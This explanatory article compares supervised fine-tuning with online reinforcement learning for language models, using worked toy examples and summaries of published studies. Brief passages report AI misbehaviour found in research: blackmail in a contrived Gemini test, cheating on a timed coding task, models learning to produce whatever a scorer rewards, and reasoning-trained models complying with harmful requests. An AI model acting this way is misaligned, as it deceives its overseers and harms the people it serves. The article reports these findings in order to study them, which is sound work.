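# Supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning for language models: what each teaches and when each is preferred

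## How does copying a written response differ from scoring the model's own?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and online reinforcement learning (online RL) are the two main ways to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In SFT, developers collect responses in advance, from people or another model, and make the model being trained more likely to produce them. In online RL, the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The process then repeats with new responses from the updated model. Most assistants in use today were trained with both methods.

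A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A program draws the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. The model therefore defines, for any prompt, a probability distribution over all possible responses, which the RL literature calls a policy, written π.

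In pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make each next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, more probable. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue a user's text instead of answering the user.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then kept writing about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The first purpose of this further training, called post-training, was to make models answer in this way instead of just continuing the text. Developers now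 also use it to improve models at mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve tools.

### Copying a demonstration

A demonstration is a response written in advance for the model to copy. Call the prompt x and the demonstration's tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The SFT loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

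Here θ stands for the parameters, and the bar means "given". A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself. Training then computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

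SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, as Lambert points out, but with different data and settings. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce responses, not users' questions. They also use a smaller step size, which for the open model OLMo 2 fell from a peak of 0.0003 in pretraining to 0.00001 in SFT. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other models.

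Now take a toy model with only three possible responses to some question. It gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. B and C are correct, and A is wrong. Each response has a single logit, and the demonstrator has written C. For a softmax, the push on the logits that raises a response's log-probability fastest is one for that response and zero for the others, minus the current probabilities:

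(0, 0, 1) − (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9)

C goes up and A, the wrong answer, goes down. B also goes down, even though it is correct, because the loss has no term for correctness. If the demonstrator had written A, the same rule would have produced (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1) and made A more likely.

The push towards the copied response equals one minus its current probability, so an unlikely demonstration changes the model more than a likely one. The same rule holds for single tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes SFT as moving the model towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the model was to write it.

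With several demonstrations, the update is the average of their pushes. If half the demonstrators write B and half write C, the average push is (−0.6, +0.2, +0.4), and it reaches zero only when the model's probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. SFT therefore pulls the model towards giving each response as often as it appears in the data.

### Scoring the model's own responses

In online RL no one supplies a response. The model produces a rollout, which is one complete response or task attempt, and a scorer returns a number, the reward. The scorer may be a program that checks the answer, a reward model that developers have trained on human comparisons, or a model that applies a written rubric. The objective is the expected reward, meaning the reward of each possible response weighted by the model's probability of writing it:

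J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all responses y

If a correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the toy model's expected reward is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. This is also its pass rate, the share of its responses that are correct.

Raising J poses a difficulty that SFT does not have. A program that marks an answer as correct gives no indication of which parameters to change. The way round it is to notice that the parameters affect J only through the probabilities, and that the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π. Two lines suffice:

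∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

The second line is an average over responses that the model itself writes, so we can estimate it by sampling: draw some rollouts, score them, multiply each score by its rollout's ∇log π, and average. This is the policy gradient. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the book's chapter on these updates, Lambert reads the product as two questions: which direction makes this response more likely, and how good was the response?

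For a given response, ∇log π is the step that SFT would take if someone had supplied that response as a demonstration. A basic online RL update is therefore an SFT update on the model's own response, multiplied by the score.

In the toy model, a rollout of A earns 0 and changes nothing. A rollout of B earns 1 and pushes the logits by (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1). A rollout of C earns 1 and pushes them by (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), just as copying C did. But the model writes B three times in ten and C only once in ten, so the expected push is:

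0.3 × (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) + 0.1 × (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) = (−0.24, +0.18, +0.06)

The logits of both correct responses now rise, and B's rises three times as much as C's. For any response, the expected gradient on its logit is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Online RL therefore most strengthens the correct response the model was already most likely to give, whereas SFT strengthens the one the demonstrator chose.

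After one step of size one, copying C takes the three probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. The expected RL step takes them to about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. Developers set the step size separately for each method, so the direction of these changes matters, while their overall size means little. The two methods differ more when a response is rare. If C had a probability of one in a million, the expected RL push on it would be less than one millionth, and most training runs would never sample it. Copying C would still give it a push of almost one.

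Unlike the toy example, a real model has no separate logit for each whole response. Its responses share tokens and parameters, so a step that favours one also shifts similar ones, by an amount we can't work out from the example's three numbers. But as in the example, rollouts enter the RL update as often as the model writes them, while demonstrations enter the SFT update as often as they occur in the data.

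The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also writes SFT itself as a policy gradient, by giving the demonstrated response a reward of one divided by its current probability and every other response a reward of zero. When the demonstration is C, the reward is 1/0.1 = 10. The model would sample C a tenth of the time, which cancels the factor of 10, so the result is again (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9). The survey concludes that SFT is a special case of RL and that techniques for one may therefore transfer to the other.

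The algebra is right, but it leaves out the difficulty of finding the response by sampling. If a demonstration has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. A model that had to sample this response before receiving the enormous implied reward would almost never receive it. SFT avoids this search because it trains on a response that has already been written.

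### Baselines and GRPO

The expected push above is an average over very many rollouts. A real update estimates it from only a few, so the estimate is correct on average but noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, six in ten rollouts from the toy model contribute nothing to the update, and the other four push the model strongly in two different directions.

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward before multiplying. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one:

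Σ π(y | x) b ∇log π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The difference r − b is called the advantage. If b is the toy model's average reward of 0.4, a rollout of A has an advantage of −0.4 and pushes the logits by (−0.16, +0.12, +0.04), so the model now learns from failures too. A rollout of B or C has an advantage of +0.6. The expected push is still (−0.24, +0.18, +0.06), but the variance of a single rollout's push, summed over the three logits, drops from 0.29 to 0.07.

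Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual choice for language models, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the reward from each partial response. The Chinese company DeepSeek removed that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts from the current model and compares each reward with the group's own average:

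Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in rollout i then receives the same advantage Aᵢ. In DeepSeek's experiments each group had 64 rollouts.

Suppose the toy model writes ten rollouts, six of A, three of B and one of C. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.22, and each wrong rollout gets −0.82. If all ten were correct or all ten were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update.

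Dividing by the standard deviation gives a success a larger advantage when successes are rarer. A single success in a group of 64 has an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half succeed. A later variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. Lambert sees a drawback to dropping it, since a lone success on a hard question may be what the model most needs to learn from.

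Response length causes a similar bias. The original GRPO averages its objective over the tokens of each response, so when advantages are equal, each token has a weight of 1/4 in a four-token response and 1/7 in a seven-token response. Several later versions also change this averaging.

GRPO also takes a safeguard from PPO. Developers often make several updates from the same batch of rollouts, and after the first, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. The algorithm therefore weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It stops pushing a token's probability up or down once the ratio has passed a limit in that direction, commonly 20 per cent above or below 1. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the limit had no effect.

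### KL divergence in both directions

There is a second way to describe what the two methods aim at. It uses the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because it averages over responses drawn from P, so responses that P rarely produces count for little.

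KL divergence compares two distributions, here the model and the target that training aims at. Forward KL, written KL(target ‖ model), measures how improbable responses drawn from the target are under the model. It is large when the model rarely produces something that the target often produces. Reverse KL, written KL(model ‖ target), measures how improbable the model's own responses are under the target. It is large when the model often produces something that the target almost never does.

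Suppose the target gives the wrong answer A a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly between B and C. One model gives each response a probability of one third, while another puts 0.98 on B and 0.01 each on A and C. The forward KL is lower for the even model (0.36 versus 1.59) because it penalizes the concentrated model for giving C so little probability. The reverse KL is lower for the concentrated model (0.63 versus 0.91) because it penalizes the even model for giving the wrong answer a third of the time, and penalizes the concentrated model much less for nearly losing C. Researchers call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking, where a mode is a region that holds much of a distribution's probability.

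SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the distribution of demonstrations to the model's distribution. This divergence equals the average SFT loss minus the entropy of the demonstrations, which measures how varied they are and doesn't depend on the model.

For online RL the matching statement needs one more ingredient. Scorers are imperfect, and a model that changes without limit in pursuit of reward may drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty from the objective:

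expected reward − β KL(model ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert shows that maximising this quantity is the same as minimising the reverse KL to a particular target distribution. The target is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the toy example, the multiplier is the same for B and C, so the target keeps their ratio of three to one.

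How much this matters depends on the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04, but KL penalties have since become less common, and many developers who train models to reason now switch them off. With no penalty, every split between B and C earns the full reward, so there is no single target and the final split depends on the path training takes.

### Two choices behind the two names

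Choosing between SFT and RL means deciding both who writes the responses and whether the model receives a text to copy or a score. Training is on-policy when the current model writes the responses, and off-policy when anything else does, including an older version of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey built around separating these two decisions, describes ordinary SFT as using off-policy responses with tokens to copy. Basic online RL differs in both respects, so a plain comparison of the two methods cannot show which difference produced a result.

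The toy model can separate the effect of scoring responses from the effect of using the model's own. If the model writes many responses and we run SFT on only the correct ones, three quarters of these are B and one quarter are C. The average push is (−0.6, +0.45, +0.15), which is 2.5 times the expected RL push. This update only copies text, but it favours B over C in the same proportion as online RL because the model wrote the text. In this case, the preference for what the model already does comes from the source of the responses, and the score is only used to filter out the wrong ones.

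The match is exact only for the first step, because training then changes the model while the stored responses stay the same. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of this by training a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on its own correct answers in two ways. One version used answers sampled once at the start, and the other kept sampling from the current model. They did about equally well early in training, but the version with fresh samples later scored clearly higher on both benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the starting and current models writing almost the same things at first and differing more as training goes on.

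Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, can use either method. Training the student to copy the teacher's responses is ordinary SFT. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher grades each token by how much more or less probable it is under the teacher than under the student. Thinking Machines Lab compares online RL and these two forms of distillation to ways of learning chess. Online RL is like playing games without a coach and learning only who won. Copying a teacher's responses is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each move the novice makes.

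The table shows how each method pushes the toy model's logits for A, B and C. The distillation values are for a teacher with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, with distance measured by the usual reverse KL.

| Method | Who writes the response | What the model receives | Push on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on others' text | A person or another model (here, C) | Tokens to copy | −0.60, −0.30, +0.90 |
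| SFT on the model's own filtered samples | The model, with failures removed | Tokens to copy | −0.60, +0.45, +0.15 |
| Distillation on the student's own samples | The model | A teacher's score for each token | −0.36, +0.03, +0.33 |
| Online RL | The model | A scorer's reward, usually one per rollout | −0.24, +0.18, +0.06 |

The distillation row shows that on-policy training does not always favour the responses the model already tends to write. The student writes every response itself, but C still rises far more than B because the teacher's scores reflect the teacher's preference.

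The table omits one combination, which is scoring responses that the current model did not write. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known example. In its standard form, it uses a fixed set of response pairs, each with one response marked as preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

Online RL is rarely strictly on-policy. The derivation of the policy gradient assumes that the model generating the rollouts is the same as the model being updated. Lambert notes that large training systems run generation and updates on separate processors to avoid idle time, so a rollout may come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

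## What does a model learn from copying written responses?

The SFT loss treats every token in a demonstration the same way, whether it belongs to a fact, a step in an argument or the layout of a list, so the loss alone doesn't determine what the model will carry over to a new prompt. Experiments since 2023 suggest that format, tone and persona carry over easily, often from a thousand demonstrations or fewer. A way of working through hard problems also carries over if the model already has the knowledge it needs. Facts the model did not know are harder to teach this way, and trying to teach them can make the model less accurate.

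### Format and tone

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, without RL. Three quarters of the demonstrations came from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, then the strongest model available, and in 65 per cent with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to do better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations.

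Very small additions to the data had visible effects. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations with several turns, and adding 30 of them greatly improved its ability to hold one. The data also included 13 responses that partly or fully declined a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis to explain such results. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. A comparison with the April 2023 version of GPT-4 can't show how close 1,000 demonstrations would bring a model to today's assistants. It also couldn't establish the hypothesis at the time, because crowd workers partly judge style when they choose the response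 they prefer.

### Persona and safety behaviour

Assistants go through further training after SFT, which could also shape how they behave when a request is harmful or a shortcut is tempting. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (Engels, Conmy, Chughtai and Nanda, June 2026) tested this on two of the company's models. The team took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT on Gemini's own data, and compared them with the production versions, which had also been through RL.

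The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- choices in ethical dilemmas, and whether the model noticed that it was in a test
- unsafe responses to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones that looked harmful
- cheating on a programming task in which a script timed the model's code
- various behaviours on 50,000 real user prompts, which other models graded.

The SFT-only and production models scored about the same on these tests, which the team had not expected. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, but limited the claim to Gemini and warned that future versions may differ.

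The post gives no scores for models with pretraining alone, so the comparison does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT. Gemini's later training left these properties largely unchanged, but that does not show that RL cannot change them. The post does not explain why SFT had so much influence.

An earlier study, *Value Drifts* (2025), suggests one possible reason. It tracked the values that models express through successive stages of training and found that SFT set them, while later training on widely used preference datasets hardly changed them. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets expressed similar values, so comparing them taught the model little about which values to prefer. Preference training did override what SFT had taught when the researchers built pairs with a wide gap in values. Gemini's RL may likewise have given little reward for changing the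 behaviors that Google DeepMind tested, but no one has checked this.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up by the same team, found that when an unwanted trait comes from SFT, deleting the demonstrations that display it often works poorly. The traits it studied included date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team took the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied who wrote the responses.

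Flash showed both traits when it copied responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it copied the responses in Olmo's own data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. With two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the student's scores also moved toward the teacher's.

The team then identified 734 prompts for which one of the two available responses mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts from the Gemini data left the date confusion almost unchanged, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's removed it. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that when the clearest examples are dropped, the model still learns the trait from similar behaviour in the remaining responses, whereas replacement responses give it something else to copy. The team could not tell whether the model infers a whole persona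 from the remaining data or generalises from milder examples of the trait.

Unlike traits copied from the teacher, Gemini's tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it is wrong depended on which prompts were in the data and hardly at all on who wrote the responses.

These results make it harder to tell whether a trait came from SFT or RL. If a teacher acquired a trait through RL, a student can acquire it through SFT alone by copying the teacher's responses. Someone who compared only the stages of the student's training would attribute the trait to SFT, even though it originated in the teacher's RL.

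Developers can also use this route deliberately. In a later update in the series, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini as having certain traits, then on synthetic conversations that displayed them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike the training data.

### Does copying transfer ability?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The fine-tuned models adopted ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13 per cent of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 81 per cent of the time. A second ChatGPT response to the same prompt used a list 83 per cent of the time. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent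 of the fine-tuned model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On tests with known answers, however, the copies did not improve in general knowledge or programming. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after it copied the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. But when the team trained the same base model on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, the model scored 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying can transfer a narrow skill, but that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a better base model or an enormous amount of data.

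By 2025, base models were trained on far more mathematics and code than before, and the responses available for copying now included long written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large model that DeepSeek trained mainly with online RL to reason at length before answering. The company then fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. For comparison, it also ran RL directly on one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps.

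| Test | RL on the 32B model | Copying R1's responses |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempts | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Copying did better on all four benchmarks, and led by 25.6 points on single attempts at the AIME. The AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and had 30 problems in 2024. MATH-500 also uses competition problems, GPQA Diamond uses doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench uses programming tasks.

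That is much more than a change in style. The comparison between SFT and RL is uneven, however, because R1's own reasoning came from RL on a far larger base model. RL on the small model could strengthen only the responses it sampled, while training on R1's responses gave it examples of solutions it might rarely have found itself.

The RL score also depends on the training recipe. *DAPO* (2025) started from the same base model and reached only 30 on the AIME with plain GRPO. Five changes to the algorithm raised the score to 50 in half as many steps as DeepSeek used, but 50 is still far below the distilled model's 72.6. DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but thought that going beyond human intelligence may still need stronger base models and larger-scale RL. Its comparison shows how to improve a small model when a better one already exists, but someone must first produce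 that better model.

Copying can work with much less data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained a model on R1's responses, including incorrect ones, to 920 old AIME problems. The model outperformed direct RL, and the paper attributes this advantage to more flexible reasoning.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety from a set of 59,029 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, on these examples in 26 minutes using 16 GPUs. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, and its MATH-500 score from 84.0 to 92.6. Training on all 59,029 examples let the model solve only one more AIME problem, while training on 1,000 examples chosen without regard to difficulty or variety gave an AIME score of 36.7.

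In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues raised the same model's AIME score from 16.5 to 63.3 by training it on 800 demonstrations. Training it instead on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a large public collection, lowered the score from 16.5 to 6.5. The starting scores differ between the two papers because the teams sampled and graded the model's responses differently.

These totals don't reflect all the work behind the demonstrations. LIMO started with tens of millions of problems and picked out those that a distilled version of R1 solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. Strong reasoning models then wrote the solutions.

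The s1 and LIMO datasets suggest that models benefited largely from learning to try several approaches, check their steps and continue for longer. A grader found that only 53.6 per cent of the solutions in s1 were correct, so many demonstrations taught a wrong answer along with the reasoning that led to it. LIMO ranked correct solutions by length and by how often they used words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". Models trained on the higher-ranked solutions did better, even though all the solutions were correct.

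Copying this way of working does little for a model that doesn't already know the mathematics. When Ye and colleagues gave the same 800 demonstrations to Qwen1.5-32B, which has the same architecture but weaker pretraining, it scored 9.2 on the AIME, compared with 63.3 for the better-pretrained model. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 2.5.

More recent experiments separate the reasoning from the mathematical content. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 maths problems with long, verified solutions. They repeated the training with the reasoning removed, leaving only the step-by-step summary and answer. Another version used long reasoning about Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024.

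| What the model copied | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 14.7 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0 | 47.7 | 16.7 |
| The same maths without the reasoning | 17.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7 | 26.0 | 2.3 |

Training Qwen3-14B on long reasoning about a number game helped it far more than training it on thousands of worked solutions to real competition problems. The game data barely helped InternLM. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models learned to backtrack and check their work, while weaker ones mainly copied the length of the reasoning.

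So manner and ability are harder to separate for reasoning than for ChatGPT's tone. A habit of checking one's work is a manner, but it produces correct answers when the model has enough knowledge to spot its errors. Habits of reasoning can also have unwelcome effects. In the same experiments, the models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes. This effect was much larger with the long reasoning than without it, although the training data contained only mathematics.

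### Continuing from its own mistakes

SFT trains the model only to continue the demonstrator's text, but in use the model must continue its own. After it makes a mistake that the demonstrator would not have made, the text it must continue is unlike the text it trained on. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the intrinsic limits of standard SFT.

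Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), which is about copying behaviour in general. Suppose that a model following the demonstrator's text picks a wrong token with probability ε at each step, and that the response has T tokens. In the worst case, every token after the first mistake is wrong too. The first mistake falls on token t with a probability of at most ε, and it spoils T − t + 1 tokens. The expected number of wrong tokens is therefore at most

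Σₜ ε (T − t + 1) = ε T(T + 1) / 2

This grows with the square of the length. If ε is 0.001, a response of 100 tokens contains about 5 wrong tokens on average. For 1,000 tokens, the formula gives about 500, but the exact worst case is about 370 because later tokens are less likely to be the first mistake. If each mistake affected only one token, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The learner acts, the demonstrator says what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and those answers are added to the training data. Errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the sequence, provided that no single mistake is too hard to recover from. On-policy distillation applies a similar idea to language models by having a teacher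 model grade the tokens the student generates.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged the quadratic result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). (Behaviour cloning is the name for SFT in research on imitation.) They analysed the loss that SFT actually uses, summed over the whole response. Their reasoning is easiest to follow when each prompt has a single demonstrated response. If the model's total loss on that response is L, it writes the response in full with probability e^(−L). The probability that it departs from the demonstration anywhere is therefore

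1 − e^(−L) ≤ L

If a whole response earns a reward between 0 and 1, the model's average reward is at most L below the demonstrator's, however long the response is. If each token can gain or lose a point, the gap is at most T × L for a response of T tokens.

L could still depend on length. If every extra token added the same amount to the loss, L would grow in proportion to T, and T × L would again grow with the square of T. Foster and colleagues argue that because the model uses the same parameters at every position, a given number of demonstrations can bring the total loss equally low for long and short responses, as long as the set of behaviours the model chooses between does not become more complex with length. They also proved that, without further assumptions, asking the demonstrator for help during training cannot in general do better than copying written responses.

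This result holds only if the model can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. A small student that copies a much larger teacher may not be able to, and then some loss remains however many demonstrations it is trained on. The theory therefore shows that copying doesn't have to fail on long responses, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular student will succeed.

The worst case also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If it instead has a 5 per cent chance of recovering at each token, the expected number of wrong tokens in a 1,000-token response falls from about 370 to about 19. That number then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response.

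Demonstrations can teach recovery if they contain mistakes followed by corrections, as long reasoning often does. In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, their model counted the letter r in "raspberry" and got two. When the researchers stopped it from ending its reasoning there and added the word "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and answered three. Forcing the model to reason for longer in this way raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7. The model had learned to correct itself, though it did not always do so unprompted. The mistakes in its demonstrations were also the teacher's, which may not be the ones the model itself tends to make.

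### Copying answers the model does not know

A different problem arises when a demonstration contains a fact that the model lacks. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, described this problem in a 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Gudibande and colleagues used his argument to explain why copying a stronger model can backfire.

Suppose that a demonstration gives the birthplace of a minor painter. If the model already stores that fact, training teaches it to report stored facts. If not, the model has no basis for producing the right town, and it learns a habit of confidently naming one that carries over to other questions. The SFT update makes this worse because it pushes hardest towards the responses to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so the least familiar answers change it most.

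Writing "I don't know" instead does not solve the problem, because a model that knows the answer then learns to withhold it. The right demonstration depends on what this particular model knows, and the person writing it usually can't tell. Schulman proposed RL as a remedy. Rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and scoring admissions of ignorance in between gives the model a reason to guess only when it is likely to be right.

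In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it when asked many times before fine-tuning. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping training early, before the model had learned most of the unknown facts, avoided most of the added errors.

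Schulman's argument predicts this, but a model that overwrote old facts while storing new ones would show a similar decline. Copying factual answers can also help. Training on ChatGPT's short answers raised the LLaMA model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, perhaps because it taught the model to give facts it already had in the form the test required. Training on general conversations instead lowered the score to 15. This fits Schulman's account, but Gudibande and colleagues attribute such falls to the mismatch between a conversational style and the tests.

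Experiments from 2026 suggest that the effect depends on what the model has to write to match the demonstrations. All three base models in the table of AIME scores scored higher on HaluEval, a benchmark of truthfulness, after Ren and colleagues trained them on mathematics with long reasoning. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 54.7 to 72.8 per cent. The answer in a maths solution follows from the problem, so a model that copies the solution seldom has to state a fact it has no way of knowing.

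## What does a model learn from scores on its own responses?

In online RL, a model trains on its own wrong answers, marked as wrong, and on its own ways of reaching right ones. Demonstrations rarely contain either. The model learns to avoid its habitual errors and to use its successful methods more reliably. Researchers disagree about whether it also gains new abilities. Some models have learned to work out what the scorer rewards and produce it, which no developer intended.

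### Mistakes that demonstrations never reach

Suppose a model is asked to find every solution of x² − 9 = 0. In 70% of its responses, it rewrites the equation as x² = 9, and 40% of those responses leave out the solution x = −3. In the other 30% of responses, it factorises the left side and finds both solutions. Its pass rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

If every demonstration factorises, the SFT loss has no term for what follows the line x² = 9. Training makes factorising more common, so the model reaches that line less often, but the data do not correct what it writes next. In online RL the model keeps reaching the line, and the scorer marks the incomplete answers wrong. As in the toy model, the expected push on an answer is its probability times its reward minus the average reward, here also multiplied by the chance of reaching the line. This gives 0.7 × 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.168 for the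 incomplete answer and +0.168 for the complete one. The SFT push on both is zero, apart from any effect that carries over through shared parameters.

GRPO gives every token in a failed rollout the same negative advantage, including those in the correct line x² = 9, so a single failure doesn't separate correct steps from incorrect ones. Successful rollouts also contain this line, and over many rollouts their positive advantages largely offset the penalty.

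In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained small Qwen models on mathematics using only the updates from incorrect responses. The models still improved, often about as much as with ordinary RL. The researchers argue that lowering the probability of a wrong response raises the probability of other responses the model was already likely to write, and in a well-pretrained model these include correct answers. A model whose likely alternatives were also wrong would gain little this way.

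A model can also learn from failures through SFT. Yu and colleagues describe recent variants that add incorrect solutions to the stored data, including one that gives each correct solution a fixed positive reward and each incorrect one a fixed negative reward. But a stored mistake is useful only while the model would still make it, whereas online RL collects new mistakes as the model stops making old ones.

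The difference may matter most for self-correction. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a reasoning model's ability to write a candidate answer from its ability to decide whether to stop or try again. They cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues that varied the share of SFT demonstrations containing a correction. Whatever the share, the trained models turned a wrong first answer into a right one only 3 to 5 per cent of the time. The models had learned to write phrases such as "I made a mistake" without learning when to change the answer. In their own experiments on arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues found that RL improved the decision more than it improved the answers.

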